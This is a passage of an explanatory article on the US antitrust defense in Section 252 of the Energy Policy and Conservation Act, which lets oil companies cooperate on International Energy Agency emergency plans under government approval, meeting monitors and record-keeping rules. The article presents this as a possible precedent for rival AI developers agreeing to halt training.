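# The US antitrust defense for oil companies in IEA emergencies, and whether AI developers would need one to halt training together

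## Why oil companies needed antitrust protection to work with the IEA

Section 252 of the Energy Policy and Conservation Act (EPCA), a US law enacted in December 1975, gives oil companies a limited defense against antitrust claims when they help the International Energy Agency (IEA) plan for and respond to oil emergencies. Sixteen oil-consuming countries founded the IEA, an intergovernmental body in Paris, in 1974. Its emergency plans depend on rival companies sharing data and deciding together where tankers should go, and that kind of cooperation may violate antitrust law, which protects competition. The defense covers work on agreements that the government approves, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervise that work.

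The arrangement is also a possible precedent for artificial intelligence. An agreement among the rival companies that develop the most capable AI systems to stop training them for a time (a training halt) would raise the same question that the oil companies pressed on Washington in the mid-1970s, of whether competitors can act together for a public purpose without risking prosecution and private lawsuits.

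### The embargo and the 1974 treaty

*Public Interest, Private Profits* (Petrini, 2014) describes how, for almost thirty years after the Second World War, the advanced capitalist countries left a growing part of their energy supply to the big oil multinationals, which also did much of the dealing with producer governments. The crisis of 1973-74 showed the weakness of relying on them in this way. During the Middle East war of October 1973, Arab producers embargoed the United States, the Netherlands and four other countries. Within a few months, according to the IEA's official history, production cuts had helped raise the benchmark price of a barrel from $2.59 to $11.65.

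The OECD, the industrial countries' economic organization, had adopted a scheme for dividing scarce oil, but it covered only the European members and needed a unanimous vote to start. Nobody formally proposed starting it, and governments and companies each did what they could alone. A panel of fifteen oil companies that was supposed to advise on the division never met. Ulf Lantzke, the IEA's first executive director, later gave several reasons for the failure, including a fear of offending the exporters, and called lack of information "the really decisive element".

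The United States called a conference in Washington in early 1974, which led to the Agreement on an International Energy Program (IEP), a treaty signed on 18 November. The Department of Justice's *Legal Authorities Available to the President* (1982) lists its members' four main duties: to hold emergency oil reserves, to keep measures ready for cutting demand, to share oil with one another in a severe shortage, and to provide an information system on the oil market. Sharing can begin only when one member, or the group as a whole, falls at least 7 percent short of its normal supply. To avoid the paralysis of 1973, the drafters had the IEA's permanent staff (the Secretariat) take the first step, finding that the shortage had reached that level, without waiting for a unanimous vote.

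### What only the companies could supply

The treaty binds governments, not oil companies, but governments could not carry it out by themselves. The IEA's history gives five reasons. Only the companies had the figures on imports, exports, production and stocks; the expertise to design a sharing system; the market knowledge to advise whether a shortage was real; the skill to run the system cargo by cargo; and control over much of the oil, along with the ships, refineries and depots that handled it.

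So the agency built company committees into its structure. About thirty "reporting companies" agreed to send it data. By one estimate, they handled 80 to 90 percent of the international oil trade outside the communist countries. An Industry Advisory Board (IAB) of senior company officials advised on policy and helped write the emergency manual. In an emergency, an Industry Supply Advisory Group (ISAG) of some twenty supply experts from the companies would work in Paris under the agency's direction while remaining employees of their firms.

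A rehearsal in the autumn of 1976 shows what the companies' help involved. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, described it in detail in *U.S. Oil Companies' Involvement In The International Energy Program* (1977). The IAB largely designed the exercise. At the start of each round, the Secretariat telexed an invented supply crisis to 31 companies, and each company reported what it would produce, import and export in that crisis. The Secretariat used these reports to compute every country's "supply right", with a formula based on past consumption, emergency reserves and demand cuts. A country with a supply right of 100 units would be owed 10 if it had only 90 available, and would owe 10 if it had 110. The companies then offered to divert shipments from countries with too much to countries with too little, and the Secretariat accepted or refused the offers until each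 country's supply was as close as possible to its supply right.

Seven experts, later nine, from Exxon, Mobil, Phillips, Texaco, British Petroleum, Shell and the German firm VEBA acted as intermediaries between the Secretariat and the companies. They checked the companies' reports for errors and helped to assess the offers. The oil was imaginary, but in a real emergency, employees of competing firms would have handled one another's current supply figures and advised on who should deliver to whom.

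The IEA divides actual cargo movements into three types. In Type 1, a company trades on its own account, taking the countries' rights and obligations into account. In Type 2, it carries out a voluntary offer that the IEA has approved. In Type 3, it acts under a mandatory order. The plans relied first on the voluntary types, with mandatory orders as a supplement.

### Where antitrust law came in

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the central text of American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade among the states or with foreign nations. A violation requires at least two independent firms. In 1973 Exxon could decide by itself to send one of its tankers to Boston instead of Rotterdam, but if Exxon and Shell had decided together which of them would supply each city, that would have been an agreement. According to the IEA, the companies dealt with the embargo individually because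 they believed that they could not coordinate, directly or indirectly. Meeting in Paris would not have exempted them from the Act, since it covers American foreign trade.

Courts judge such agreements by one of two tests, both of which the Supreme Court developed in oil cases. In 1911, when it upheld the breakup of Standard Oil, the Court read the Act to forbid only unreasonable restraints. Under this "rule of reason", a judge weighs an agreement's good and bad effects on competition. In 1940, in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.*, the Court ruled against major refiners that had coordinated purchases of surplus gasoline in the Midwest to prop up its price. It held that price fixing among competitors is unlawful in itself, so courts don't consider whether the price was fair or the motive good. This "per se rule" also applies to rivals that divide up markets or customers.

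Much of what the IEA wanted would probably have fallen under the rule of reason. Exchanging figures on oil stocks, for instance, can help or harm competition, depending on who sees them and how old they are. Oil sharing was more dangerous legally, because an agreement among competitors on which countries each would supply looks like a division of markets. A company could reasonably have argued that governments had designed the program and that a court should therefore look at its effects, but relying on that argument would have been risky after *Socony-Vacuum*. The refiners in that case had claimed that federal officials knew of and encouraged their buying program. The Court replied that only the procedure Congress had laid down could confer immunity, and that officials' knowledge or tacit approval did not.

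Companies that shared oil under an IEA plan could have faced antitrust cases from the Justice Department, private plaintiffs and the states. The Justice Department can prosecute violations of section 1 of the Sherman Act as crimes. In December 1974, a month after the treaty was signed, Congress raised the offense from a misdemeanor to a felony with up to three years in prison (the maximum is now ten), so a supply expert on loan to the IEA in Paris could have risked prison. Private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses. An independent refiner in Texas whose crude oil went to Italy under a sharing plan could have brought such a suit, and the Justice Department could not have stopped it even if it supported the plan. States have their own antitrust laws, so a state attorney general might also have sued over gasoline prices after the same diversion.

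The FTC could also bring cases under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and can reach conduct that the Sherman Act does not. In July 1973, three months before the embargo, it used section 5 to accuse the eight largest American oil companies of monopolizing refining in parts of the country. The case was still open when Congress debated EPCA, and the FTC did not drop it until 1981.

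The government had also sued five of the largest companies in 1953, charging a conspiracy to control the foreign oil trade. Standard Oil of New Jersey, which later took the name Exxon, denied the charges and settled. The revised settlement in *United States v. Standard Oil Co. (New Jersey)* (U.S. District Court, S.D. New York, 1968) barred the company from joining competitors to fix prices, allocate markets or limit production abroad where American trade was affected. The company also had to abandon old agreements, including a set of "Draft Principles of Emergency Arrangements" from September 1939. The settlement ran until November 1985, so it still bound Exxon when the company sent an expert to the 1976 rehearsal. However, one clause allowed the company to use the benefits of any international agreement to which the United States was a party, or of any act of Congress, including the Defense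 Production Act.

### Exemption, immunity, defense

A legislature that wants competitors to cooperate can protect them in more than one way. An exemption takes the conduct outside the antitrust laws, as Congress has done for certain agreements among ocean shipping lines. An immunity leaves the laws in place but removes liability under them. Shortly before the first oil agreement, Congress granted one to steel producers that had limited their exports to the United States at the State Department's request. Under *19 USC 2485*, no person "shall be liable for damages, penalties, or other sanctions" for taking part in those limits. A defense gives less protection because the conduct remains open to challenge. A company that is sued or charged must raise the defense in court and prove that it meets the conditions, after paying for lawyers and perhaps for years of document production.

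US statutes do not consistently distinguish between "exemption", "immunity" and "defense". The shipping provision, the U.S. Code's *46 USC 40307*, has "exemption" in its heading and "immunity" in its text. Section 252, printed in the U.S. Code's *International voluntary agreements*, uses both "immunity" and "defense". Subsection (a) concerns the "availability of immunity from the antitrust laws", and subsection (d) lets the Attorney General withdraw "any immunity which may be conferred by subsection (f) or (j)". But subsection (f), which provides the antitrust protection, creates a "defense" and puts most of the burden of proof on the company. Subsection (j) creates another defense, against claims for breach of contract. The statute therefore uses "immunity" loosely for protection that works as a defense. GAO made the same distinction in 1977, writing that the 1975 act offered a defense "instead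 of an antitrust immunity".

### From the first agreement to Section 252

Some oil companies held back from the IEA's early preparations and insisted that their governments give them antitrust protection first. In 1976 the companies obtained a letter from a senior European Commission official, who wrote that the planned actions were "not in themselves incompatible" with Europe's competition rules. By the early 1980s they doubted that the letter would protect them from challenges by member states or private litigants, and in 1983 they secured a formal ten-year exemption.

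The US executive branch used an existing law, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which let the President shield voluntary agreements among competitors from antitrust prosecution if they served national defense. The law was an awkward fit because it was written to mobilize industry in wartime, while the IEA's purpose was mainly economic. The Department of Energy's *Voluntary Agreement and Plan of Action to Implement the International Energy Program* (1998) reproduces the text of the later agreement, which still includes the President's finding that a large loss of world oil would impair "defense mobilization efforts". On that basis he asked a number of American companies to join a voluntary agreement, which took effect with official approval on 2 April 1975. The companies accepted monitoring and record-keeping in return for the antitrust protection.

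Congress was meanwhile rewriting the rules in two bills, which were completed within a week of each other. One renewed the Defense Production Act, which had lapsed on 30 November 1975, and wrote detailed safeguards into section 708. It also added a section 708A for IEA work, which would cease to apply if the other bill, EPCA, became law. The White House file on the renewal, the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1975* (1975), records the agencies' disagreement over how much supervision the companies would tolerate.

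The Justice Department thought the new procedures largely codified what it already did, but it objected to a "good faith" test, which would make it harder to prove in court that an action was protected. The General Services Administration, which handled government supply, feared that such phrases would discourage companies from joining. The Federal Energy Administration (FEA), which was responsible for the oil agreement, worried most about the lapse. It wrote that there must be "no doubt" about antitrust immunity for the IEA program, and Congress passed a separate bill to close the gap. Only the FTC fully supported the safeguards, arguing that immunity should reach no further than the goals that justified it. None of the agencies asked the President to veto the bill.

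These letters set out the risk of giving too little protection. Companies that doubted they were protected would stay away, as some already had, and the United States would be unable to carry out a treaty it had signed. The opposite fear was that the IEA's committees would become a government-approved cartel. A Senate antitrust subcommittee held hearings on the petroleum industry on six days that autumn, while EPCA was still under negotiation. GAO later reported that Congress had wanted stronger antitrust oversight than the Defense Production Act provided. The central worry, in GAO's words, was that meetings of competing oil companies to determine market allocations "raise significant antitrust questions".

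The Senate passed EPCA in a final vote of 58 to 40 on 17 December, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 94th Congress > Senate > Vote 604* (1975), and it became law five days later. Section 252 addressed the first fear with a defense that covered civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state law, and that left the accuser to prove a company had acted in order to injure competition. To address the second, it required government approval, monitored meetings and full records. It also barred the use of section 708, the older route, for the IEA's program. Together, the two bills ruled out voluntary agreements on international oil supply for any purpose other than the IEA's, as the FEA had complained they would.

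The 1975 agreement ended on 21 March 1976, ninety days after EPCA became law, and a new Voluntary Agreement under Section 252 replaced it the same day. With some exceptions, the new agreement excluded anything that would affect the production, refining, transport or sale of oil inside the United States. The director of the FTC's Bureau of Competition told GAO that Congress had knowingly accepted some risk to competition in exchange for the companies' help. The bureau's monitors found no discernible harm in the 1976 rehearsal, which used altered and outdated figures, but said that a real emergency with current data might be different.

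## How the agreement, its plans and its participants are approved

Before an oil company can get the Section 252 defense for helping the IEA, the government must approve the Voluntary Agreement, then the company's membership in it, and usually a plan of action describing what the companies will do in an emergency. The Department of Energy, the Justice Department, the FTC and the State Department share these decisions.

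A hypothetical case helps show who can block a new participant or a plan. Calder Oil, a refiner in Louisiana, wants to join the Voluntary Agreement, and the companies already in it want a plan for lending one another tankers while the IEA is sharing out oil.

### The rules and the agreement

Under Section 252, the Secretary of Energy sets the detailed procedure by regulation. The Attorney General must approve the regulation, and both officials must first consult the FTC and the Secretary of State. The rules are in Title 10, Part 209 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), or 10 CFR Part 209. The FEA, the Energy Department's predecessor, issued them on 13 February 1976, five weeks before the Voluntary Agreement took effect. One subpart covers drafting an agreement, and another covers drafting plans and carrying out both agreements and plans. A company that breaks these rules cannot use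 the defense.

The Energy Department has not updated Part 209 to match the statute. The text still gives powers to an "Administrator", a title left over from the FEA. It also covers only the treaty's provisions on oil sharing and information, although in 1998 Congress extended the defense to coordinated stock releases. Read literally, Part 209 has no procedure for companies that help with a stock release. The Voluntary Agreement has one because the government amended it that same year.

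The Attorney General approves the agreement itself, after consulting the FTC. The statute requires both antitrust agencies to take part "from the beginning" in drafting it, and each can propose an alternative that would do less harm to competition and still achieve substantially the same purpose. The FTC must also send the Attorney General its views on whether to approve the agreement, and publish them in the Federal Register.

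The Secretary of Energy must submit the text to both agencies at least 20 days before anyone acts on it, but the Attorney General has no deadline to respond. If the Attorney General never answers, the agreement is not approved and the companies have no defense under it.

For example, on 7 July 1998 the Department of Energy sent draft amendments to the agreement to Justice for approval and to the FTC and State for comment. The FTC replied on 21 July that it had no objection, but noted that the draft lacked details of how the companies would deal with each other and with the IEA. State gave its support on 24 July. Justice approved the draft on 27 July, explaining that its role had been to ensure that the companies could not use the agreement "to collude on prices". The notice appeared on 4 August, and the changes were to take effect 20 days later.

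The process was to take about seven weeks, but much of the work came before the first letter, when staff from the four agencies settled the text with the IEA's Secretariat and lawyers for several of the companies. They also had a deadline, because the IAB was due to discuss a test of stock releases on 11 September.

Together, the statute and the Voluntary Agreement divide the decisions like this:

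| Decision | Who must agree | Who advises |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules (Part 209) | Energy and Justice | FTC, State |
| Approving the Voluntary Agreement | Justice | FTC |
| Amending or revoking it | Justice | Energy, FTC, State |
| Admitting a company | Energy and Justice | FTC |
| Approving a plan of action | Energy and Justice | FTC |
| Revoking a plan | Justice, alone or at Energy's initiative | Energy, FTC, State |
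| Expelling a company | Energy | Justice, FTC, State |

The FTC cannot veto any of these decisions, but it can write rules for its own part of the work, use its ordinary investigative powers to enforce them, and ask the Attorney General at any time to cancel an approval.

### How a company joins

Calder Oil can join the Voluntary Agreement only at the government's written request. The Secretary of Energy first decides whether Calder's participation is appropriate to the agreement's purposes, then sends its name to the Attorney General, who consults the FTC and approves or refuses. If the Attorney General approves, the Secretary may send Calder the request, and Calder becomes a participant by accepting in writing. The Federal Register carries a notice of the request and the acceptance.

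Calder may start the process by asking for a request to join, but both officials must agree to admit it. The agreement is aimed at firms with "a significant role" in the oil business, so a small refiner might not qualify. The companies already in the agreement have no vote on Calder's admission, whereas the members of a cartel choose their own partners. The government therefore decides which competitors get the legal protection.

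If Calder joins, the defense can also cover its affiliates, which are any firm that owns more than 50 percent of Calder, any firm in which Calder owns more than 50 percent, and any other firm with the same majority owner. Calder must tell the Energy and Justice Departments about each affiliate and explain why it should be included, and either department can refuse. A joint venture that two oil companies own equally falls outside this rule. That is probably why Caltex, which Chevron and Texaco owned half each, had its own entry in the Energy Department's 1998 list of participants.

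The eleven participants on that list were Amoco, Ashland Petroleum, ARCO Oil and Gas, Caltex, Chevron, Conoco, Exxon, Mobil, Phillips, Shell Oil and Texaco, all of which were also IEA reporting companies. Seventeen years earlier, GAO (1981) had counted 21 American firms among the 47 companies in the IEA's voluntary industry group. American participation seems to have shrunk a good deal, though the two counts may not measure exactly the same thing.

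Mergers have since combined most of the eleven. Exxon merged with Mobil, Chevron with Texaco, and Conoco with Phillips, while BP bought Amoco and ARCO. The government does not seem to publish a current list. The Department of Energy's *International Energy Agency Meetings* (2025), a notice of two meetings that March, refers to "U.S. company members of the IAB" but names none. The arrangement is still in use. The IAB was due to meet in Paris on 17 and 18 June 2026, according to PRIA's *Energy Officials Schedule Standard Paris Planning Meetings* (2026), a website's summary of a federal notice.

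Joining the agreement does not give Calder a seat on the IAB or any other IEA committee. To get a seat, it needs an invitation from the IEA and approval from both the Energy and Justice Departments, and the Energy Department must inform the FTC. Approval for a committee also covers its subgroups, as long as Calder gives ten days' written notice before joining one. Either department can later withdraw its consent to a subgroup.

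### How a plan of action gets approved

Calder can now help write the tanker plan, but only at meetings of groups that the government has allowed it to join. Under the statute, as printed in the U.S. Code, the plan must describe the types of "substantive actions" that companies may take and be as specific as is reasonable given what is known when the Attorney General approves it.

The detail required by the second condition depends on circumstances. Before a crisis, nobody can know which ships will be where, so the plan could let companies lend tankers, combine part-cargoes and exchange unloading slots at ports without naming a vessel or a port. The same wording might fail if the companies submitted it during a crisis, when they already knew which routes were short of ships. The Voluntary Agreement lets them add detail to a plan as their planning continues. They also have reason to be precise,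 because in court they must show that an action was specified in the approved documents or within the documents' "reasonable contemplation".

The Energy Department then submits the plan to the Justice Department and the FTC, and at least 20 days must pass before the companies can use it. During drafting, the FTC might object that the lending scheme would show Calder its rivals' shipping schedules, and propose that IEA staff match the ships to the cargoes instead. The Justice Department could make that change a condition of approval, but the FTC could only recommend it, because the statute requires only the Attorney General's approval. The Voluntary Agreement also requires the Secretary of Energy's approval, so either official can stop the tanker plan.

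Congress can also stop part of a plan. For plans approved since July 1985, the defense does not cover Type 1 activities, the trades that companies make on their own account, until the Secretary has sent the plan to Congress and waited 90 days of continuous session. Adjournments of more than three days do not count toward the 90. During the wait, Congress can remove the Type 1 protection by passing a joint resolution, which needs the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The wait ends early if either chamber votes such a resolution down.

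This step has no exception for emergencies. If the tanker plan covered Type 1 deals and the Energy Department drafted it only after a crisis had begun, the companies would probably have no protection for those deals in the first three months. In practice, the government has avoided this problem. GAO's *International Energy Agency* (1988) describes an early draft of the second plan of action that would have protected some Type 1 deals. The agencies had trouble ensuring that companies would report enough for antitrust monitoring, and the version that Energy and Justice approved covered only Type 2 deals, in which the IEA approves each company's offer.

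In normal times, the tanker plan fails if Justice does not respond. But a plan submitted during an international energy supply emergency counts as approved under the Voluntary Agreement unless Energy or Justice notifies the participants of its disapproval within 20 days after Justice and the FTC receive it. The Secretary can shorten that period with the Attorney General's consent.

That rule may be weaker than it looks, because it appears only in the agreement. Section 252 forbids anyone to carry out a plan "unless approved by the Attorney General". A tanker owner who lost business to the lending scheme could sue and argue that silence is not approval. Calder would reply that the Attorney General approved the Voluntary Agreement with that rule in it. It could also cite another clause, under which the companies keep their defense if an official fails to act. Calder has a reasonable case, but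 an agreement cannot create a defense that the statute withholds, so a cautious lawyer would ask for a signed approval even in a crisis.

The government still reviews individual deals after it approves the plan. If Calder lends a tanker to Exxon during an emergency, it normally has to notify Energy and Justice within 72 hours of the end of the week of the loan. It must identify the companies, state the quantities of oil involved, and explain how the loan carries out the plan. After consulting State, either agency can disapprove the loan if it finds that it does not carry out the plan. Calder can still raise the defense for what it did before the notice of disapproval.

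### Withdrawal, expulsion and revocation

Calder can leave the Voluntary Agreement on 30 days' notice, once it has met its existing obligations. In an emergency, the Secretary of Energy can delay its departure for up to 60 days, which prevents a company from promising ships and then leaving when the ships become valuable.

The Secretary can also expel Calder from the whole agreement or from a single plan, with ten days' written notice. The agreement mentions one ground for expulsion, failure to correct an action that the government disapproved, but doesn't limit the Secretary to that ground. It also doesn't provide for a hearing. The Secretary must consult Justice, the FTC and State, but none of them can prevent the expulsion.

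The Attorney General can amend or revoke the agreement or any plan at any time. The FTC or "any interested person" can request this, so an independent refiner or a consumer group could do so. Before changing or ending the agreement itself, the Attorney General must normally give the participants 20 days' notice, but can decide to give less.

Revoking a plan affects only what companies do afterward. If Calder lent a tanker in March and the Attorney General revoked the plan in May, Calder could still use the defense for what it did in March and April. Companies would have little reason to rely on an approval if a later administration could cancel it retroactively. If the loan was meant to run until September, the rest of it would be harder to defend, because the agreement gives companies up to 90 days to finish what they have started when an emergency ends but has no similar period for a revoked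 plan.

### Reports to Congress

The Attorney General and the FTC must each report to Congress and the President on how the companies' work under Section 252 affects competition and small business. Until 1995 they had to report at least every six months. Congress then changed this to intervals appropriate in view of "significant developments and issues", which leaves the timing largely to the agencies.

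Congress once had stronger control because Section 252 had an expiry date. Congress extended the section ten times between 1979 and 1984, sometimes for only a month or two. The last extension became law on 20 March 1984, eleven weeks after the previous term ran out. In July 1985 Congress removed the section's own expiry date and, in the same law, added the 90-day review of Type 1 plans. A general expiry clause still covered that part of EPCA, and Congress had to keep renewing it until the Energy Policy Act of 2005 removed the clause.

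## Rules for meetings, records and confidential data

Once Calder Oil has joined the Voluntary Agreement, its staff can meet rival companies and exchange data with them, but only under rules that let the government monitor them. By default, Section 252 requires oil company meetings to be run much like public hearings. Most of the IEA's company committees meet under a looser rule, which doesn't require meetings to be open to the public but still requires a federal employee to be present.

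### Who can attend

Under the default rule, a full-time federal employee must call and chair any meeting to develop or carry out a voluntary agreement or a plan of action. The Attorney General, the FTC and committees of Congress must get advance notice with an agenda. The public must get the same notice, except during an international energy supply emergency. Any interested person, including consumers and other oil companies, may attend and has a statutory right to present data and arguments orally and in writing. If the Energy Department set up a group to draft the tanker plan, an independent refiner outside the Voluntary Agreement could attend and object to it.

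One of the two exceptions in Section 252 lets bodies that the IEA created, such as the IAB and the ISAG, meet without admitting outsiders or having a federal chair, so an oil executive can chair the IAB. Congress probably saw that foreign governments and companies would not accept an American official in charge of an international agency's committees. The exception does not mention notice, so the Department of Energy still announces meetings that the public cannot attend.

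The other exception lets the President close a meeting, or limit attendance, if wider disclosure would harm American foreign policy. The President must first consult the Secretaries of Energy and State and the Attorney General. This power applies to meetings about plans of action and about carrying out the Voluntary Agreement, but not to meetings held to write such an agreement. The President cannot use it to exclude representatives of congressional committees.

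A federal monitor must attend even when one of these exceptions applies. Section 252 says that "no meetings may be held" to develop or carry out an agreement or plan unless a regular full-time federal employee is present, and it has no exemption for emergencies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Conduct of meetings* applies the same rule to IEA bodies. If the monitor's flight to Paris were cancelled, Calder's representative would have to stay out of the meeting or persuade the others to wait, because Calder could lose the defense by taking part without a monitor.

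The monitor does not have to be an antitrust lawyer, and Section 252 has no rule for what the monitor should do if the conversation turns to prices.

Companies must normally tell the Department of Energy about a meeting 14 days ahead, though the department can accept shorter notice. They must give the time, place, agenda and expected participants, and the number of subgroups, if any, that will meet at the same time, so that the department can send enough monitors. The department must publish its own notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, at least seven days before the meeting. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Initiation of meetings* allows a shorter period for "emergency circumstances, IEP requirements or other unanticipated circumstances".

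In an international energy supply emergency, the public notice requirement no longer applies, and the department can alert the antitrust agencies and Congress by telephone if it confirms the message in writing. Once the ISAG convenes, the Voluntary Agreement allows the group to treat its work as one continuous meeting, so its experts would not have to announce a new meeting each time they met to match cargoes.

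### Transcripts and company records

The government must keep a full record of every meeting. Under the regulations, as reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, it must also keep a word-for-word transcript unless time or other overriding circumstances make one impracticable, or the principal participants represent foreign governments. If someone other than a federal employee takes the notes, the monitor must check them and correct any gaps.

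The rules also cover what the companies tell each other outside meetings. If Calder's shipping manager phones Exxon about the tanker plan, the two companies must record who spoke, when, by what means and what they discussed. They can agree on which of them will write the record, and one record can cover several calls on the same day. An email needs no separate record if they copy it to the Energy Department with "Voluntary Agreement" marked on its first page. A brief note is enough for a call about hotel bookings.

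Companies and officials must normally deposit their records with the Energy Department within 15 days after the end of the month. During an international energy supply emergency or a test of the oil-sharing system, the deadline is seven days after the end of the week. The Justice Department, the FTC and the State Department can read these records. The Justice Department has issued nearly identical rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *International Energy Program*, so the Energy Department could not relax the record-keeping duties by changing only its own regulation.

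Members of the public can request these records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act normally lets agencies withhold several kinds of material, including confidential commercial and financial information. Under section 252, however, they can withhold only material classified for defense or foreign policy reasons, material that another statute requires them to keep secret, and trade secrets. Calder might therefore have trouble keeping its freight costs out of a released transcript, because they are commercial information but probably not trade secrets.

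Classification could keep much more information secret. In August 1976, President Ford issued an executive order that provided for classifying certain information from the IEA's advisory bodies. Three years later, Congress was concerned enough about secrecy to order a report on how the agencies reviewed and withheld transcripts, and on whether a single agency should do the classifying.

The same law, passed in November 1979, gave congressional committees access to any transcript the rules require, as soon as practicable and no later than 14 days after the meeting. This can be well before the ordinary deadline for depositing records. After a meeting on 1 June, the transcript would not have to reach the Energy Department's files until 15 July, but a committee could insist on reading it by 15 June.

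Each company must also keep full records of its own actions under the Voluntary Agreement for five years, including internal documents about any meeting. It must hand them over promptly if the Energy Department, the Justice Department or the FTC asks in writing. An investigator could therefore compare what Calder's representative told the IAB with what the representative wrote to the head office afterward.

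The emergency reports on joint actions, due within 72 hours of the end of the week, must also name someone who can answer the government's questions. The Department of Energy can allow more time, and an approved plan can set different reporting rules. If the week ends on Saturday, as it does for depositing records, the government might not learn of a deal made on a Sunday until Tuesday, nine days later. The reports therefore don't let officials review a deal before the companies make it.

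### How confidential data moves

Exchanges of confidential data between competitors carry a particular antitrust risk, because a company that knows its rivals' stocks and shipments can predict their prices. Suppose Calder wants to tell the IAB how much crude oil is in its storage tanks. The Secretary of Energy must first approve the exchange of that type of data in writing, after consulting the State Department, and the Attorney General must agree, after consulting the FTC. Since the approval covers a type of data, Calder would not need a new one for each month's figures.

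The Energy Department or the IEA must then combine Calder's figures with those of other companies before anyone else sees them, so that, as far as possible, nobody can identify any individual company. The method works poorly when few companies contribute. If Calder and one rival together hold 100 units of oil and Calder holds 30, Calder can work out that the rival holds 70. The Secretary can also allow companies to exchange identifiable figures if the Attorney General agrees that this is necessary to develop, test or carry out the IEA's emergency measures.

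Once the President has declared an international energy supply emergency and the Energy Department has notified the companies, they can give the IEA and one another whatever types of confidential data the approved plans reasonably require, without prior written approval. They must tell Energy, Justice and the FTC which types they have exchanged, and supply the data on request. The Energy Secretary can impose conditions on further exchanges but cannot undo earlier ones. A coordinated stock release like the one in 2026 does not by itself start such an emergency, so the ordinary approvals would still apply.

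Confidential data is most exposed in the ISAG, whose members would still work for competing firms. The Voluntary Agreement forbids them to give their employers confidential information they learn through the group about any other oil company, unless the employer needs it for the oil-sharing procedures or for other procedures the government has approved. If Shell offered a cargo for Rotterdam and Calder was to receive it, Calder's expert could tell Calder the delivery details, but not how much oil Shell had left in its tanks.

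This ban depends heavily on the honesty of individuals. The agreement sets no waiting period before an expert can return to a trading or supply job, so an expert could go back still knowing a competitor's position from the week before. It is also unclear whether the record rules would cover a private call from Paris to the expert's own head office, since they mostly concern communication between companies. Any internal document that resulted from the call would have to be kept under the five-year rule.

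Section 254 of EPCA, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Exchange of information with International Energy Agency*, covers data that the government itself collects. The Secretary of Energy passes the data to the State Department, which forwards it to the IEA. The government must first combine or disguise trade secrets and confidential business figures so that, as far as feasible, they don't identify the companies that supplied them.

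During an international energy supply emergency, the government can send the IEA identifiable data about oil sharing. At other times, it can send identifiable business data if the President certifies that the IEA has security measures to prevent leaks. That permission lapses if the President finds that other member countries aren't sending the IEA the data they owe. Geological data has stronger protection because the President's certification doesn't cover it.

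Section 254 also lets the President stop a transfer that would "prejudice competition, violate the antitrust laws", or conflict with national security. A company that believes a transfer has damaged or will damage it can petition the President to change the procedure. But the President does not have to stop a harmful transfer, and the power covers only data that the government sends under section 254. If Calder sent its figures directly to the IEA under the Voluntary Agreement, the safeguard would be the written approval or, in an emergency, the Secretary's power to set conditions.

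### The meetings of June 2026

For example, during a crisis, the Department of Energy published a notice on 8 June 2026 that the IAB would meet on 17 and 18 June, in Paris and online, alongside two committees of government officials, the Standing Group on Emergency Questions and the Standing Group on the Oil Market. The notice was meant to let representatives of American companies attend the officials' meetings.

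The attendance list included:

- IAB members and their lawyers
- members of the two standing groups
- the Departments of Energy, Justice and State, the FTC and GAO
- committees of Congress
- the IEA and the European Commission
- anyone whom the IAB, the standing groups or the IEA invited

An independent refiner or a consumer group could not attend without an invitation.

The agenda for 17 June began with a session for IEA member countries only. It included an item on emergency data collection and one on "IEA Collective Action", the agency's term for measures such as a joint stock release. The session's title suggests that it excluded company representatives, so officials may have discussed the most sensitive decisions without them. The next session was "open" only in that it also admitted association countries, which work with the IEA without being members. It covered disruption to supplies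 of liquefied petroleum gas, policy responses to the energy crisis, and the crisis's effects on electricity.

The agenda for 18 June covered oil stocks, jet fuel and how long reconstruction would take after the war in the Middle East. Two other items, "US Industry Response to Crisis" and "Traders Perspective", probably needed the closest monitoring. A general account of how refiners had coped would be harmless, but a company that described its plans for the next month would be telling its competitors what to expect.

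The companies also held an online preparatory meeting on 10 June to review the emergency group's agenda. This meeting would not qualify for that exception to the transcript rule because no foreign officials were principal participants, though the main meetings probably would. A federal monitor had to attend this meeting too.

The notice appeared nine days before the main meetings, which met the seven-day rule, but only two days before the preparatory one. Several earlier notices did worse:

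| IAB meetings | Notice published | Days before the first main meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 21–22 March 2024 | 14 March | 7 |
| 26–27 March 2025 | 26 March | 0 |
| 25–26 June 2025 | 20 June | 5 |
| 19–20 November 2025 | 13 November | 6 |
| 25–26 March 2026 | 23 March | 2 |
| 17–18 June 2026 | 8 June | 9 |

The Department of Energy gave exactly seven days' notice in March 2024 but less than that with all three notices in 2025. It attributed the delays in the March and June notices to "unavoidable logistical issues". A department official signed the March notice on the afternoon of 20 March, Washington time, more than four hours after the companies' preparatory meeting was due to begin in Paris. The Federal Register scheduled it for publication on the day the main meetings opened. The June notice appeared the day after the preparatory meeting. The November notice appeared on the day of the preparatory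 meeting, and the department gave no reason for the delay.

"Logistical issues" might count as unanticipated circumstances under the regulation, but the March 2025 notice had already listed the dates of the June and November meetings. The short notice in March 2026 is easier to excuse if the energy crisis had disrupted the IEA's plans. The March 2026 date comes from a website's summary, PolicyRisk's *IEA Gears Up for Paris Meetings on Global Energy Crises* (2026).

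Late publication of the notice gives members of Congress and competitors less time to read the agenda and raise concerns. If the notice appears after the preparatory meeting, outsiders cannot object before the companies talk. Late notice affects attendance less than it would for an open meeting, because the public could not have come anyway.

The June 2026 notice also listed meetings for 17 to 19 November 2026, including an emergency exercise on the first two days. As of early October, the Energy Department did not seem to have published a notice for them, and the seven-day rule would not require one until 10 November. In the past two years, the companies have held their preparatory meeting six or seven days before the main ones. The department would have to publish by about 3 November to give seven days' notice of that meeting too.

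## What the defense protects in court, and what it does not

The rules for meetings and records matter in court because an oil company that breaks them can lose the defense. Suppose a refiner in Texas sues Calder Oil, claiming that Calder and its rivals diverted crude oil away from it under an IEA plan. To use the defense in section 252(f), Calder must prove that:

- it is in the oil business
- it acted to develop an agreement or plan, or to carry out an approved one
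- it followed section 252 and the rules made under it
- if it was carrying out an agreement or plan, the approved text specified the action or reasonably contemplated it

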